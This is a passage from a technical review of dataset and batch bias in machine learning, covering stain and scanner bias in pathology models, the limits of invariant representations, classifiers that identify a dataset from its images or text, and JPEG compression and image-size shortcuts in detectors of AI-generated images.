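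| Model | TCGA | Camelyon | Oesophageal cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.82 → 0.85 | 0.80 → 0.94 | 0.95 → 0.97 |
| UNI2-h | 0.80 → 0.86 | 0.54 → 0.90 | 0.92 → 0.96 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.62 → 0.79 | 0.02 → 0.70 | 0.77 → 0.93 |
| Phikon | 0.62 → 0.73 | 0.01 → 0.24 | 0.80 → 0.91 |

The fine-tuning data included none of the five Camelyon centres, so the gain carries over to new hospitals, though Phikon's score there is still poor. Most models also improved on other benchmarks, such as predicting gene expression from a slide. The paper doesn't explain the training method.

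*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) presents a method called SPECTRA and publishes its code. The training data come from PLISM, a public collection in which researchers cut consecutive slices from one set of 46 human tissues, stained them with 13 different recipes, and scanned each on seven scanners. This is the pathologist's version of measuring a reference sample in every batch. Each training step works as follows:

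1. Pick two combinations of stain and scanner, and 900 spots in the tissue.
2. Compute the embeddings of all 1,800 patches.
3. For each patch from one combination, compare its embedding with all 900 from the other.
4. Adjust the model so that the patch from the same spot becomes more similar and the other 899 less so.

In simplified form, the loss for spot *i* is

−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ],

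where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between spot *i* in the first combination and spot *j* in the second, and τ is a constant, here 0.07. All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so recognising the scanner doesn't help find the match. Only the tissue does.

SPECTRA raised the PathoROB index of all seven models tested. Phikon-v2 went from 0.47 to 0.84, and the other six, which started between 0.60 and 0.86, all ended near 0.9. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers also used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. But the models' average AUC also improved on 38 slide-classification tasks that the researchers did not use for that decision. For several models, the predicted probabilities became less accurate.

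A reference sample corrects only for differences introduced by the steps it went through, as with the Quartet samples. The PLISM slices were all fixed the same way and differ only in stain and scanner, so SPECTRA can't directly train a model to ignore differences in how hospitals preserve tissue.

### Correcting the embeddings

Fine-tuning needs access to the model and a lot of computing power. Correcting the finished embeddings takes less computation. In *Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications* (2024), Murchan, Ó Broin and colleagues applied ComBat, the program from the gene-expression studies, to embeddings of colon and stomach cancer slides from TCGA, with the submitting site as the batch. For one model, the AUC for recognising the site of a colon cancer slide fell from 0.960 to 0.506. The AUC for microsatellite instability, a genetic feature that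 helps doctors choose a treatment, barely changed, from 0.667 to 0.669. Race and response to treatment became harder to predict.

Murchan and colleagues take this as a sign that ComBat removed the shortcuts and kept the biology. But their figures show no significant association between microsatellite instability and site in the colon data, so removing the differences between sites was unlikely to affect how well it could be predicted. Race and treatment response did vary with site. Murchan and colleagues also ran ComBat without the labels, which removes part of any real difference between groups when the labels are unevenly distributed across sites. The AUC would therefore drop whether ComBat had removed shortcuts or real biological differences.

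A simple correction may work fairly well. Filiot and colleagues plotted one model's embeddings of the same tissue from seven scanners, and the clouds of points had similar shapes but different positions, as if each scanner had added a constant. They nevertheless argue that correcting the finished embeddings can't remove the whole effect. Their evidence is that fine-tuning changed the model many layers before the output and made patches from different scanners easier to match. But they compared matching only with the original model, not with corrected embeddings.

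PathoROB is a more direct test. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that even stain normalisation followed by batch correction of the embeddings did not eliminate the drops in performance between centres. BIFOLD likewise describes the reduction as substantial but incomplete.

### The cost of hiding the hospital

Adversarial training builds the correction into the network. One part of the network turns images into features. A second part, the discriminator, learns to predict from the features which hospital an image came from, while training adjusts the first part to make the discriminator fail. A third part predicts the diagnosis. If the training succeeds completely, the features are invariant, meaning their distribution is the same in both hospitals.

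DeGrave and colleagues had pointed out that this can't work when hospital and disease are completely confounded. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved that it has a cost whenever the disease is more common in one hospital than in the other. Call the hospitals A and B, and let ε be the share of patients that the classifier gets wrong in each. Then

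ε(A) + ε(B) ≥ ½ [ d(labels) − d(features) ]²,

as long as d(labels) is at least as large as d(features). Here d(labels) measures how much the distribution of diagnoses differs between the hospitals, and d(features) does the same for the features. Both are the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For a yes/no diagnosis with rates *p* and *q*, the divergence is

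H((p + q)/2) − [H(p) + H(q)]/2, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

In the first section's example, 30% of hospital A's patients and 5% of hospital B's have the disease. The divergence is H(0.175) − [H(0.30) + H(0.05)]/2 = 0.669 − 0.584 = 0.085, so d(labels) is 0.292. If the features are perfectly invariant, d(features) is 0, and the two error rates must add up to at least 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. This holds even if the disease is clearly visible on every slide and a classifier without the constraint would make no mistakes. If the features still differ a little, with d(features) at 0.1, the minimum falls to 1.8 points.

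For perfectly invariant features, a simpler argument gives a much higher minimum error. The mixture of features is the same in both hospitals, so the classifier must label the same share of patients as sick in both. If it labels 5% as sick, it misses at least 25 sick patients per 100 patients at A. If it labels 30% as sick, it raises at least 25 false alarms per 100 patients at B. Any share in between splits these errors between the hospitals, so the two error rates always add up to at least 25 percentage points. Under complete confounding, the same argument gives 100 points, which is no better than tossing a coin. The general bound is looser, but it also covers features that are only partly invariant.

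Equal disease rates bring the bound down to zero, but they don't guarantee success. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which half of the cases in each domain are positive and a simple rule classifies both domains perfectly. In the first domain, the measurement lies between −1 and 0, and the upper half is positive. In the second, it lies between 1 and 2, and the lower half is positive. Adding 1 to the first domain's measurements and subtracting 1 from the second's makes the feature invariant, since both then run from 0 to 1. But the upper half is still positive in the first domain and negative in the second, so any classifier that uses the shifted measurements and is always right in the first domain is always wrong in the second.

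*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) says that combining invariant features with low error in the training domain is fundamentally flawed when label rates differ. Its alternative, conditional distribution matching, matches the features within each class, so that hospital A's sick patients resemble hospital B's sick patients, and likewise for healthy patients. The hospitals' overall mixtures of features can still differ as much as their disease rates do. This method needs labels, or good estimates of them, from both hospitals.

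SPECTRA avoids the problem without labels because its training data shows the same tissue under every combination of stain and scanner. The share of tumour is therefore the same in each combination, and the loss matches each patch with its own counterpart in another. Training doesn't force slides from a hospital with many sick patients to look like slides from a hospital with few.

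## Telling which dataset an image or a text came from

Computer vision researchers were training classifiers to recognise where an image came from long before anyone tried it on slides or X-rays. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) made this a game called "Name That Dataset". They trained a simple linear classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets used for object recognition. It named the correct dataset for 39% of new images, compared with the 8% or so expected if every dataset had been a fair sample of the visual world.

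Some of the datasets were built for different purposes, such as showing whole scenes or single objects, which would make them easier to tell apart. So Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets. The classifier still scored 61%, against 20% for guessing. The car pictures also differed between datasets, with one tending to show side views, for example, and another including many racing cars.

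These differences came with worse performance on other datasets. When the pair trained programs to find images containing cars, the average precision (a measure of how well a program ranks images with cars above those without) was 53.4% on the dataset a program had trained on and 27.5% on the others.

### Three collections from the web

Over the next decade, researchers built much larger and more varied collections. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three of them: YFCC, which has 100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr; CC, which has 12 million captioned images from the internet; and DataComp, which has a billion captioned images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They trained a network on a million images from each collection and tested it on 10,000 others from each. The network identified the right collection for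 84.7% of the test images, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing.

They also tried all 20 ways of choosing three collections out of six, and accuracy was above 80% in 16 of them. The other four all included both DataComp and LAION, another collection of captioned images from Common Crawl. Collections with a common origin seem harder to tell apart, as one would expect if the network recognises how people gathered the images.

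To see what memorisation looks like, Liu and He drew three "pseudo-datasets" at random from YFCC, so that nothing distinguished them. With 1,000 images in each, the network memorised every training image but got about 33% on new ones, which is chance. It couldn't memorise the training images when each set had 100,000. With the real collections, by contrast, more training images gave better results. Random crops and other alterations, which make memorising harder, raised accuracy from 43.2% to 72.4% when the network had 10,000 images per collection.

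People are much worse at telling the datasets apart. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4% accuracy, and only two got more than half right. They noticed some real patterns, such as white backgrounds in DataComp and scenery in YFCC.

Finally, Liu and He tested whether the network had learned features useful for ordinary tasks. They trained a linear probe on its features to sort photographs into the 1,000 object categories of ImageNet, a standard benchmark. The probe got 27.7% right, compared with 6.7% when the network had random weights. Training the network to tell six collections apart raised the probe's accuracy to 34.8%. Methods designed to learn general features reach 68 to 77%. The network had therefore learned something about what is in the pictures, but these results don't show how much of its 84.7%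 accuracy depends on that.

### Accuracy as a distance between sources

For two sources, the best possible accuracy has an exact meaning. Let P(x) be the share of the first source's items that look like *x*, and Q(x) the same for the second. The total variation distance between the sources is

TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

summed over every possible *x*. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

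If a test contains equally many items from each source, the best strategy is to name whichever source has more items like the one at hand. This is right with probability ½ Σ max(P(x), Q(x)). The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their difference, so

best accuracy = ½ (1 + TV).

*Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (Tao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the same result in terms of the lowest possible error, ½ − ½ TV.

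Suppose that a classifier can see only the size of an image:

| | Source A | Source B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Large | 10% | 50% | 40 points |

The distance is half of 0.8, or 0.4, so the best accuracy is 70%. Answering "A" for small and medium images and "B" for large ones reaches this accuracy, because it gets 90% of A's images and 50% of B's right.

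A classifier's accuracy also gives a lower bound on the distance. For example, 70% accuracy means that the distance is at least 0.4. If a classifier does no better than guessing, the datasets may still differ, because a better classifier might tell them apart.

In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small classifier to distinguish answers by the language models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Its error rate was 48.7%, so the two models looked almost identical. A much larger classifier reduced the error rate to 30% on the same two models, which raised the lower bound on the distance between them from 0.03 to 0.40.

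A classifier's measured accuracy also depends on which examples happen to be in the test set. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) accounts for this. Its lower bound on the distance between two sources is the sum of the classifier's accuracies on them, minus 1, minus an allowance for sampling error. Mansour and Heckel tested on 400 answers from each model. If the errors were evenly divided between the models, the 95% lower bound is about 0.35 for the large classifier and below zero for the small one, so the small classifier's result is no evidence of any difference.

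A classifier's accuracy can also be low when two datasets differ greatly in only a few items. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, compare sets of road tests for self-driving cars, where one version of the software may have driven in harder traffic than another. They train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If it does moderately well, they look for groups of similar traffic situations in which it is unusually confident, and reweight those situations so that both versions face the same mixture. In one artificial example, where the sets differed in only one region of the data, the classifier's overall accuracy was just 53.1%.

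### Web text after different filters

Mansour and Heckel's main experiment used seven large corpora of text for training language models: C4, FineWeb, RefinedWeb, DolmaCC, RedPajama-V2, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu. All seven come from Common Crawl, and their makers processed it in similar ways, extracting the text from web pages, filtering out unsuitable pages with simple rules, and removing duplicates. Some also used a trained model to select the better pages.

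The classifier, a language model with 160 million parameters, told C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb apart with 74.8% accuracy. With five of the corpora, its accuracy was 60.7%, where guessing would give 20%. On pairs, its accuracy ranged from 69% (C4 and DolmaCC) to 99% (DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb). Two machine-learning researchers who tried to tell C4 from FineWeb averaged 63%, compared with 87% for the classifier.

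The way developers process web pages seems to matter more for the classifier's accuracy than when the pages were written. C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019 and DolmaCC from crawls between 2020 and 2023, yet the classifier was least accurate at telling these two datasets apart.

Some signatures have obvious causes. DCLM-Baseline's developers used an extraction tool that very often puts line breaks between sentences. FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that a model judged to be educational, and the classifier could tell the two apart with 78% accuracy. That signature comes from filtering alone, since every page in FineWeb-Edu was already in FineWeb.

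To find out what else reveals which corpus a text came from, Mansour and Heckel used a language model to rewrite the texts of C4 and FineWeb and trained a new classifier each time.

| Version of the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Rewritten sentence by sentence, same format | 83.2% |
| Rewritten more freely | 79.5% |
| Rewritten with as little formatting as possible | 66.0% |
| Original wording, without line breaks, lists and extra spaces | 72.4% |
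| Word counts only | 63.5% |

Formatting clearly matters, since removing it without changing the wording lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points. The exact wording matters less. When a language model sorted texts into 13 topics, corpora with similar filters had similar mixtures of topics, and C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb had much more advertising than corpora with stricter filters.

These figures don't show how much of the signature comes from format, vocabulary or content, because each accuracy is only a lower bound and the classifier for the word counts was much simpler than for the other versions.

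A language model trained on one corpus also predicts the others less well. Mansour and Heckel trained the same small model on each corpus and on an equal mixture of all seven, using the same total amount of text each time. On each corpus, the model trained on that corpus did best and the one trained on the mixture came second, but the mixture did best on two outside benchmarks. This supports pooling sources even when they are easy to tell apart, as long as no label correlates with the source.

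### From training data to generated text

A language model learns how likely each next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text before it. If a blank line follows 40% of the sentences in its training data, a well-trained model will put a blank line after about 40% of its own. It will also use particular words and topics about as often as the training data does, so the text it generates has the patterns that distinguish that dataset from others.

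Mansour and Heckel tested whether text generated by a language model can be traced to the dataset the model was trained on. They used three public models, each trained on a single corpus (RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline or FineWeb-Edu), and prompted each with a single token. A classifier trained only on the original corpora identified the correct corpus for 89.15% of the generated texts, compared with 89.76% of real texts.

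Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) found a similar result for images in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*. They trained a separate image generator on each of Liu and He's three collections. A classifier was 77.6% accurate at telling the generators' images apart, compared with 82.0% for the real images. This is weaker evidence than the text experiment because the classifier was trained on generated images and could have learned quirks of the individual generators.

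If a model reproduces its training data's signatures, it should also reproduce their proportions. Suppose a developer trained a model on 70% web pages and 30% books without disclosing the mix. An outsider could estimate it by having the model generate a few thousand texts, classifying each as web page or book, and counting. Mansour and Heckel tried this on two models whose mixtures were public, one with four sources and one with seven. The counts from 2,048 texts per model came close to the true proportions for most sources. When they used the seven-source classifier on texts from the four-source model, the classifier assigned almost none to scientific papers or the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, two of the three sources absent from that model's training data.

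The third missing source was C4, but the method mistook some ordinary Common Crawl text for it. This is understandable because C4 is a selection from Common Crawl.

Known error rates can correct for this kind of confusion. Let *a* be the share of real C4 texts that the classifier calls C4, *b* the share of other texts that it calls C4, and *q* the share of generated texts that it calls C4. If the true proportion is π, then

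q = aπ + b(1 − π), so π = (q − b) / (a − b).

With *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.34, the true proportion is 0.2, well below the raw count of 0.34. The correction assumes that the classifier makes the same mistakes on generated text as on real text. It also becomes very unstable when *a* and *b* are close, as they are when two corpora contain the same material in different proportions. The classifier can only choose among the sources it was trained on, so it will assign text from any other source to one of them.

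Chatbots are harder to examine because they respond to a single-token prompt by offering help, so Mansour and Heckel gave them questions from a public collection called OpenHermes instead. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were hard to tell apart on these questions but easier to tell apart on two other sets. Mansour and Heckel suggest that DeepSeek's training data may have included GPT-4o's answers to OpenHermes questions. When they trained a third model, Qwen, on GPT-4o's answers, the accuracy of telling Qwen from GPT-4o fell from 97.4% to 79.8%. This makes the explanation plausible, but two models can also end up with similar answers for other reasons.

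### Subject matter or image size?

A classifier may be able to tell two collections apart even if neither is faulty. One may contain more landscapes, or the classifier may be using the original size of the files.

Liu and He tested whether low-level traces alone could explain the network's accuracy. When they blurred the images, added noise, changed the colours or lowered the resolution, the accuracy mostly stayed between 75 and 81%. It was still 68.4% when they shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels. They concluded that the network used more than these traces.

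Zeng and colleagues looked for the subject matter directly. They converted every image into some reduced form and trained a new classifier on the result:

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original image | 82.0% |
| Image after compression and reconstruction by a neural network | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Map of which kind of object is where | 69.8% |
| Long written description | 66.1% |
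| One-sentence description | 63.8% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |

The written descriptions are the strongest evidence that the collections differ in content, because a description of a beach doesn't reveal how many pixels the photograph had. The model that wrote them saw the images, though, so the descriptions could still contain a faint trace of image quality. YFCC has many outdoor scenes and groups of people, while DataComp has products and graphics on plain backgrounds.

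Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that most of the accuracy nevertheless comes from image size. They were struck that a network with only 7,000 parameters had scored 72.4% in Liu and He's work, far above the human average. A network that small is unlikely to understand pictures better than people do.

The three collections have different typical image sizes. Researchers resize all images to the same dimensions before training, but shrinking a large photograph and enlarging a small one leave different traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou generated 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 × 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and gave them to three networks trained on the real collections. The networks assigned 75 to 83% of them to DataComp. When the textures were 640 × 640 pixels, a size typical of CC, the networks assigned 49 to 57% to CC. The networks must have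 been using size, since nothing else in the textures could explain why their answers changed with it.

It is harder to say how much the networks relied on resizing traces. When Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank every image to 112 × 112 pixels and then enlarged it again, accuracy fell from around 85% to around 70%, but this step removes fine detail as well as resizing traces. Liu and He had still got 78.4% at 64 × 64 pixels, with a hundred times as many training images. In another experiment, networks given only the difference between an image and its resized copy reached 88 to 89%, which was better than usual. But that difference also shows the edges of objects, so it still contains some of the image's content.

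Saleknia and Sabokrou's alternative is to leave out the dataset labels until the end:

1. Turn each image into an embedding with DINOv2, a foundation model that its developers trained to give the same embedding to different crops and recolourings of one picture.
2. Compress the embeddings to 20 numbers.
3. Sort the images into three clusters of similar embeddings.
4. Match the clusters to the three collections in the most favourable way, and count how many images land in the right one.

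The result was 46.95%, compared with 84 to 87% for ordinary classifiers. The method is strong enough to find some groupings, since it recovered the ten categories of a standard object dataset with 81.8% accuracy. It also passed a test in which the content was identical. Saleknia and Sabokrou enlarged DataComp images with software that adds artificial detail and mixed them with the originals. A classifier trained on the labels told the two versions apart 95% of the time, while clustering got 50%, the same as guessing.

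They conclude that the collections differ much less in content than people had thought. The resizing experiments justify part of this, since they show that the 84.7% is not a reliable measure of how different the collections' subjects are.

But 46.95% isn't a good measure of that either. Clustering finds the biggest divisions among the images, such as people against landscapes, and these can cut across all three collections even if each has its own mixture of subjects. Like any classifier, clustering gives only a lower bound on the total variation between two sources, so a poor score doesn't prove that they are alike. A linear probe on the same DINOv2 embeddings got 66.9%. Some of that may come from image size, which the embeddings still encode, but Zeng and colleagues reached almost the same figure with written descriptions. Saleknia and Sabokrou also tried every number of clusters from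 two to ten. The match with the collections was always weak and showed no upward trend, though ten clusters is very few for the variety of pictures on the web.

Someone checking whether a collection represents the visual world can ignore a size cue, but someone training a diagnostic model can't, because a network that recognises a hospital from its X-ray compression can use that to predict the diagnosis. A supervised classifier will use any difference between datasets, which is an advantage for finding collection signatures.

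### Recording the source instead of guessing it

All these experiments are attempts to recover information that the people who assembled the data once had, but a developer can instead keep that information. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to name the dataset behind an answer when a developer asks.

The model learns from each question and answer in two forms. One is the ordinary form. In the other, a special debug marker comes before the question, and a tag naming the source dataset comes after the answer. The training loss is the sum of the two,

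L = L(answer) + β L(answer and tag, given the marker),

where β sets how much the tags count. Without the marker, the model answers as usual and gives no tag.

Mo and colleagues tried this on two models with eight billion parameters and five datasets on subjects such as medical questions and invented authors. The models gave the right tag for about 96% of new questions, while a separate classifier trained to name the dataset was right for 98 to 99%. The main advantage of the tags is therefore convenience, since the model produces them along with its answer.

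The tags did do better than the separate methods in a multiple-choice test with single-letter answers, where the separate methods failed badly. But those methods apparently had only the letter to work from, while the model had also read the question. In another test, where an answer drew on two sources, the models named both at least once in ten attempts in over 99% of cases, but the scoring didn't penalise wrong tags in the other attempts.

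Developers can also use a tag to block a dataset. If they put the tag and the marker in front of a question, the model refuses to answer when the question comes from that dataset. The model refused close to 100% of questions from the blocked dataset and almost none from the others.

Mo and colleagues' method resembles keeping batch as a variable in a statistical model, which Nygaard and colleagues recommended over correcting the data. Both approaches leave the data unchanged, and both need someone to record the source during collection. The method can't help with a model that is already trained, just as researchers can't add a batch term for dates that weren't recorded.

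They use the record differently, though. A regression takes batch as an input and adjusts for it when estimating the effect under study. In DebugLM, the source is an output that the model predicts after answering, without adjusting the answer for it.

An older method for images is closer to the regression. *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias* (Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, 2012) gives a classifier one set of weights *w* that all datasets share and a separate correction Δᵢ for each dataset *i*. The score of an image with features *x* is (w + Δᵢ)·x. During training, the corrections can capture what is specific to each dataset. The classifier then uses *w* alone for images from a new source.

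Neither kind of record helps when confounding is complete. If all the medical questions come from one dataset, a language model can learn to give the right tag just by recognising that a question is medical. Mo and colleagues' five datasets mostly cover different subjects, so their results don't show whether a tag identifies the dataset the model learned its answer from or just the one the question resembles. A direct test would be to retrain the model without the tagged dataset and see whether the answer changes.

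## File formats in datasets of real and AI-generated images

Researchers train detectors of AI-generated images on a collection of photographs and a collection of generated images. The two usually come from different places, so a network can appear to detect generated images when it has only learned to tell the collections apart. The photographs are mostly JPEG files of many sizes from the web. The generated images come straight from a few programs, each with its own fixed sizes, and researchers save them as PNG files, a format that loses no detail. In all six common datasets listed in *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024), all or most of the photographs had been JPEG-compressed and the generated images had not.

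### What JPEG compression leaves behind

A JPEG encoder splits an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block by 64 numbers, which give the strengths of 64 patterns ranging from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It divides each number by a step size and rounds the result, which discards more detail when the step is larger. The file stores the rounded numbers and the 64 step sizes, known as the quantisation table, because software needs both to rebuild the picture.

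The traces are therefore in both the file's header and its pixels. The header contains the quantisation table and the image's width and height. In the pixels, faint edges appear along the borders of the blocks, and the numbers that describe the blocks cluster at multiples of the step size. *Training CNNs in Presence of JPEG Compression* (2020) adds that different software can leave different traces.

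Saving a JPEG image as a PNG file replaces the header but keeps the traces of JPEG compression in the pixels. *Deep Multi-scale Discriminative Networks for Double JPEG Compression Forensics* (2019) mentions methods that use such a file to estimate the step sizes to which JPEG rounded the image's coefficients. A second JPEG compression doesn't erase the traces of the first either. *Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization* (2021) gives an example that rounds coefficients to multiples of 7 and then to multiples of 2. After the first compression, a coefficient can only be 0, 7, 14, 21 and so on. The second changes 7 to 6 or 8 and leaves 14 as it is, so values such as 2, 4, 10 and 12 hardly occur. An image compressed only once, with a step of 2, has no such gaps.

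### Detectors that respond to compression and size

Grommelt and colleagues studied GenImage, which combines photographs from ImageNet with images from eight generators. Most of the photographs have a JPEG quality of 96 out of 100. The team trained standard networks on photographs and one generator's images, then tested them on images from the other generators. The networks were nearly perfect on the generator they had trained on but poor on most of the others.

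When the team compressed the generated test images, even at quality 95, the networks classified many more of them as photographs. The networks may have used compression as a sign of a photograph, or compression may have destroyed the traces of generation. To find out which, the team tested uncompressed photographs of faces, which have no such traces. A network trained on images from the generator Midjourney classified 80.5% of them correctly before compression, 94.8% after compression at quality 95, and all of them at quality 60. The network was therefore using compression as evidence that an image was real.

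Detectors can also use image size to tell real images from generated ones, because resizing leaves traces, as in the web collections. The networks resize every image to 224 × 224 pixels, so a typical photograph in GenImage, at about 450 pixels, loses half its width, while a 256-pixel image from the generator GLIDE barely shrinks. Grommelt and colleagues tested for this effect by training networks on equally compressed images. The networks made more mistakes on photographs about the same size as the generated images they had trained on. For example, the network trained on BigGAN, whose images are 128 pixels wide, recognised most photographs as real except those with a side of 100 to 150 pixels.

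### Equalising both

The team then built training sets in which neither compression nor size predicted the label:

1. Keep only photographs with a JPEG quality of 96, and compress the generated images at the same quality.
2. Keep only photographs whose sides measure 450 to 550 pixels, and use only the three generators that produce 512-pixel images.
3. Take as many photographs as generated images from each ImageNet category.
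4. Crop every image to 450 pixels before shrinking it to 224.

This resembles the matched test sets in the cough study, except that the researchers matched the training data. Matching left about 75,000 of the 320,000 training images, yet the networks improved. The table shows the average accuracy across GenImage's generators. Each network was trained without images from most of these generators.

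| Network | Original training data | Equalised training data | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 71.7% | 82.7% | 11.1 |
| Swin-T | 74.1% | 85.8% | 11.7 |

The size cue often fails on images from other generators. A network trained on GLIDE could learn that an image that barely shrinks when resized is generated. That rule works for two other generators with 256-pixel images, but it misses every Midjourney image, because those are 1,024 pixels wide and shrink more than the photographs do. If half of the test images are generated, the rule's accuracy on Midjourney is at most 50%. Once size no longer predicts the label, the network has to use other cues, and some traces of generation are common to several generators. Removing the size cue reduced accuracy where the cue had carried over to another generator. Networks trained on Stable Diffusion became about 7 points less accurate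 on images from Wukong, which are the same size as Stable Diffusion's.

Every generator's images in GenImage are uncompressed, so a network that recognises compression should do well on all of them. Grommelt and colleagues therefore expected networks trained on equally compressed real and generated images to be worse at detecting unseen generators, but equalising compression alone made the networks slightly better. They suggest two possible reasons, neither of which they tested. The traces of generation that these networks learned instead may survive resizing better than traces of compression do. Or generators trained on JPEG photographs may reproduce traces of compression, so that the original networks had learned to tell real compression from one generator's version of it.

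### Telling bias from fragility

A detector that gets worse on compressed images may be biased, or may simply have lost the traces it needs. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, separate the two by looking at the detector's scores. Let C(x) be the predicted probability that image *x* is generated, and T(x) the same image after compression. The score shift is

Δ(x) = C(T(x)) − C(x).

The measure is based on how much compressing an image shifts the detector's score, where a positive shift is towards "generated". The shift is averaged separately over photographs and generated images, and the two averages are added. If compression only hides the traces the detector relies on, the detector becomes less sure about both kinds of image. The shifts might then be +0.3 for photographs and −0.3 for generated images, which add up to 0. If the detector treats compression as a sign of a photograph,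 both shifts are negative, say −0.1 and −0.6, and the sum is −0.7. The final measure is the absolute value of this sum, averaged over several compression strengths, and ranges from 0 to 2.

Ricker and colleagues tried it on three detectors trained on the same 800 photographs and 800 generated images. The measure was 0.05 for the detector trained with random compression of both classes, 1.06 for the one trained with only the photographs compressed, and 0.88 for the one trained with only the generated images compressed.

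Of six published detectors, two, AIDE and SPAI, shifted clearly towards predicting "real" as JPEG compression increased. On one pair of datasets, AIDE's average accuracy was higher on compressed images than on the originals, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the bias.

The bias can also distort published scores. In *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2024) compared detectors on several collections of photographs. One detector, DIRE, had an AUC of 0.995 when distinguishing images generated by SDXL from compressed photographs, but 0.471 with uncompressed photographs. Its average AUC across all generators was at least 0.997 on three of the four compressed collections and below 0.5 on both uncompressed ones. On the fourth compressed collection, LSUN, it was only 0.534, so JPEG compression may not fully explain the differences.

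### Reading only the file header

Real and AI-generated images can have the same file format and pixel dimensions but different file headers. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, tested several detectors on 1,000 photographs of faces and 1,000 faces generated by StyleGAN, all JPEG files of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. The best detector, a version of AIDE, had an AUC of 0.996.

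After a reviewer's question, Singh and colleagues read the quantisation tables of the first 250 files in each class. All the photographs shared one table, and all the generated faces shared another. The step sizes added up to 1,483 for the photographs and 375 for the generated faces, so the photographs were much more heavily compressed. A program could separate these files perfectly without reading any pixels. Singh and colleagues concluded that they couldn't tell how much of the 0.996 came from traces of generation.

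The detector had not trained on these files, so the difference in compression could raise its score only if it had already learned to associate compression with photographs. This is plausible, since Ricker and colleagues found that bias in a version of AIDE trained on other data. Compressing all 2,000 images the same way and rescoring them would help settle the question, but Singh and colleagues didn't do this. On a second set of 80 screenshots, the detector's AUC was 0.46. The screenshots had no such difference in compression, but they also showed different subjects and came from different generators, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

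A header check can be done without a detector, by training a simple classifier only on each file's format, dimensions, quantisation table and other metadata. The classifier's AUC should be close to 0.5. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) reports such a check on Chameleon, a benchmark of images from the web. All 14,863 photographs were exactly 500 pixels wide, compared with only one of the 11,170 generated images.

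A failed header check shows that a cue is available, but detectors may not use it. Pandey measured how much detectors relied on image size by giving each generated image the dimensions of a randomly chosen photograph. Resizing and recompressing an image can itself lower a detector's score, so he also made a control set with the same processing but the original proportions. At a false alarm rate of 5%, one detector's detection rate fell from 84.0% to 75.8%. The processing accounted for 5.8 percentage points of the drop, and the other 2.4 came from losing the size cue and from some cropping. The detectors in this test reduce every image to a fixed square and hadn't trained on Chameleon. A detector trained on files collected the same way as Chameleon's could rely on width much more.

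### Findings that survived equal compression

Correcting the format doesn't always change the conclusions. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) examined detection methods that need no training on labelled images. One method passes an image through part of an existing image generator and measures how much it changes, since generated images tend to change less than photographs. Another adds noise to the image and measures how much a foundation model's embedding of it changes.

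On 1,500 images from GenImage, one version of the first method had an AUC of 0.740 on the original files and 0.762 after heavy JPEG compression, so compression appeared to help detection. Zhou and Wang then re-encoded every image at quality 95 before applying the heavy compression. This time the AUC rose only from 0.749 to 0.760, and almost all of that rise came from BigGAN images.

Most of their other findings stayed the same. Re-encoding changed the overall AUCs by at most 0.01 on images without heavy compression. The methods still did well or badly on largely the same generators. The noise method still did worse than guessing on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, with an AUC of 0.41 before and 0.40 after. Changing the network that measures the difference between two images had a much larger effect, raising the first method's AUC by 0.085.

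A likely reason is that these methods, unlike Grommelt and colleagues' networks, had never trained on GenImage's labels, so they could not learn to associate compression with real images. But a trained detector can pass such a check too. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) reports that its detector still performed well after training on PNG files alone. For video, *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) found that compressing the real and generated training videos with different methods had a negligible effect on most networks' accuracy.

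### What re-encoding can't fix

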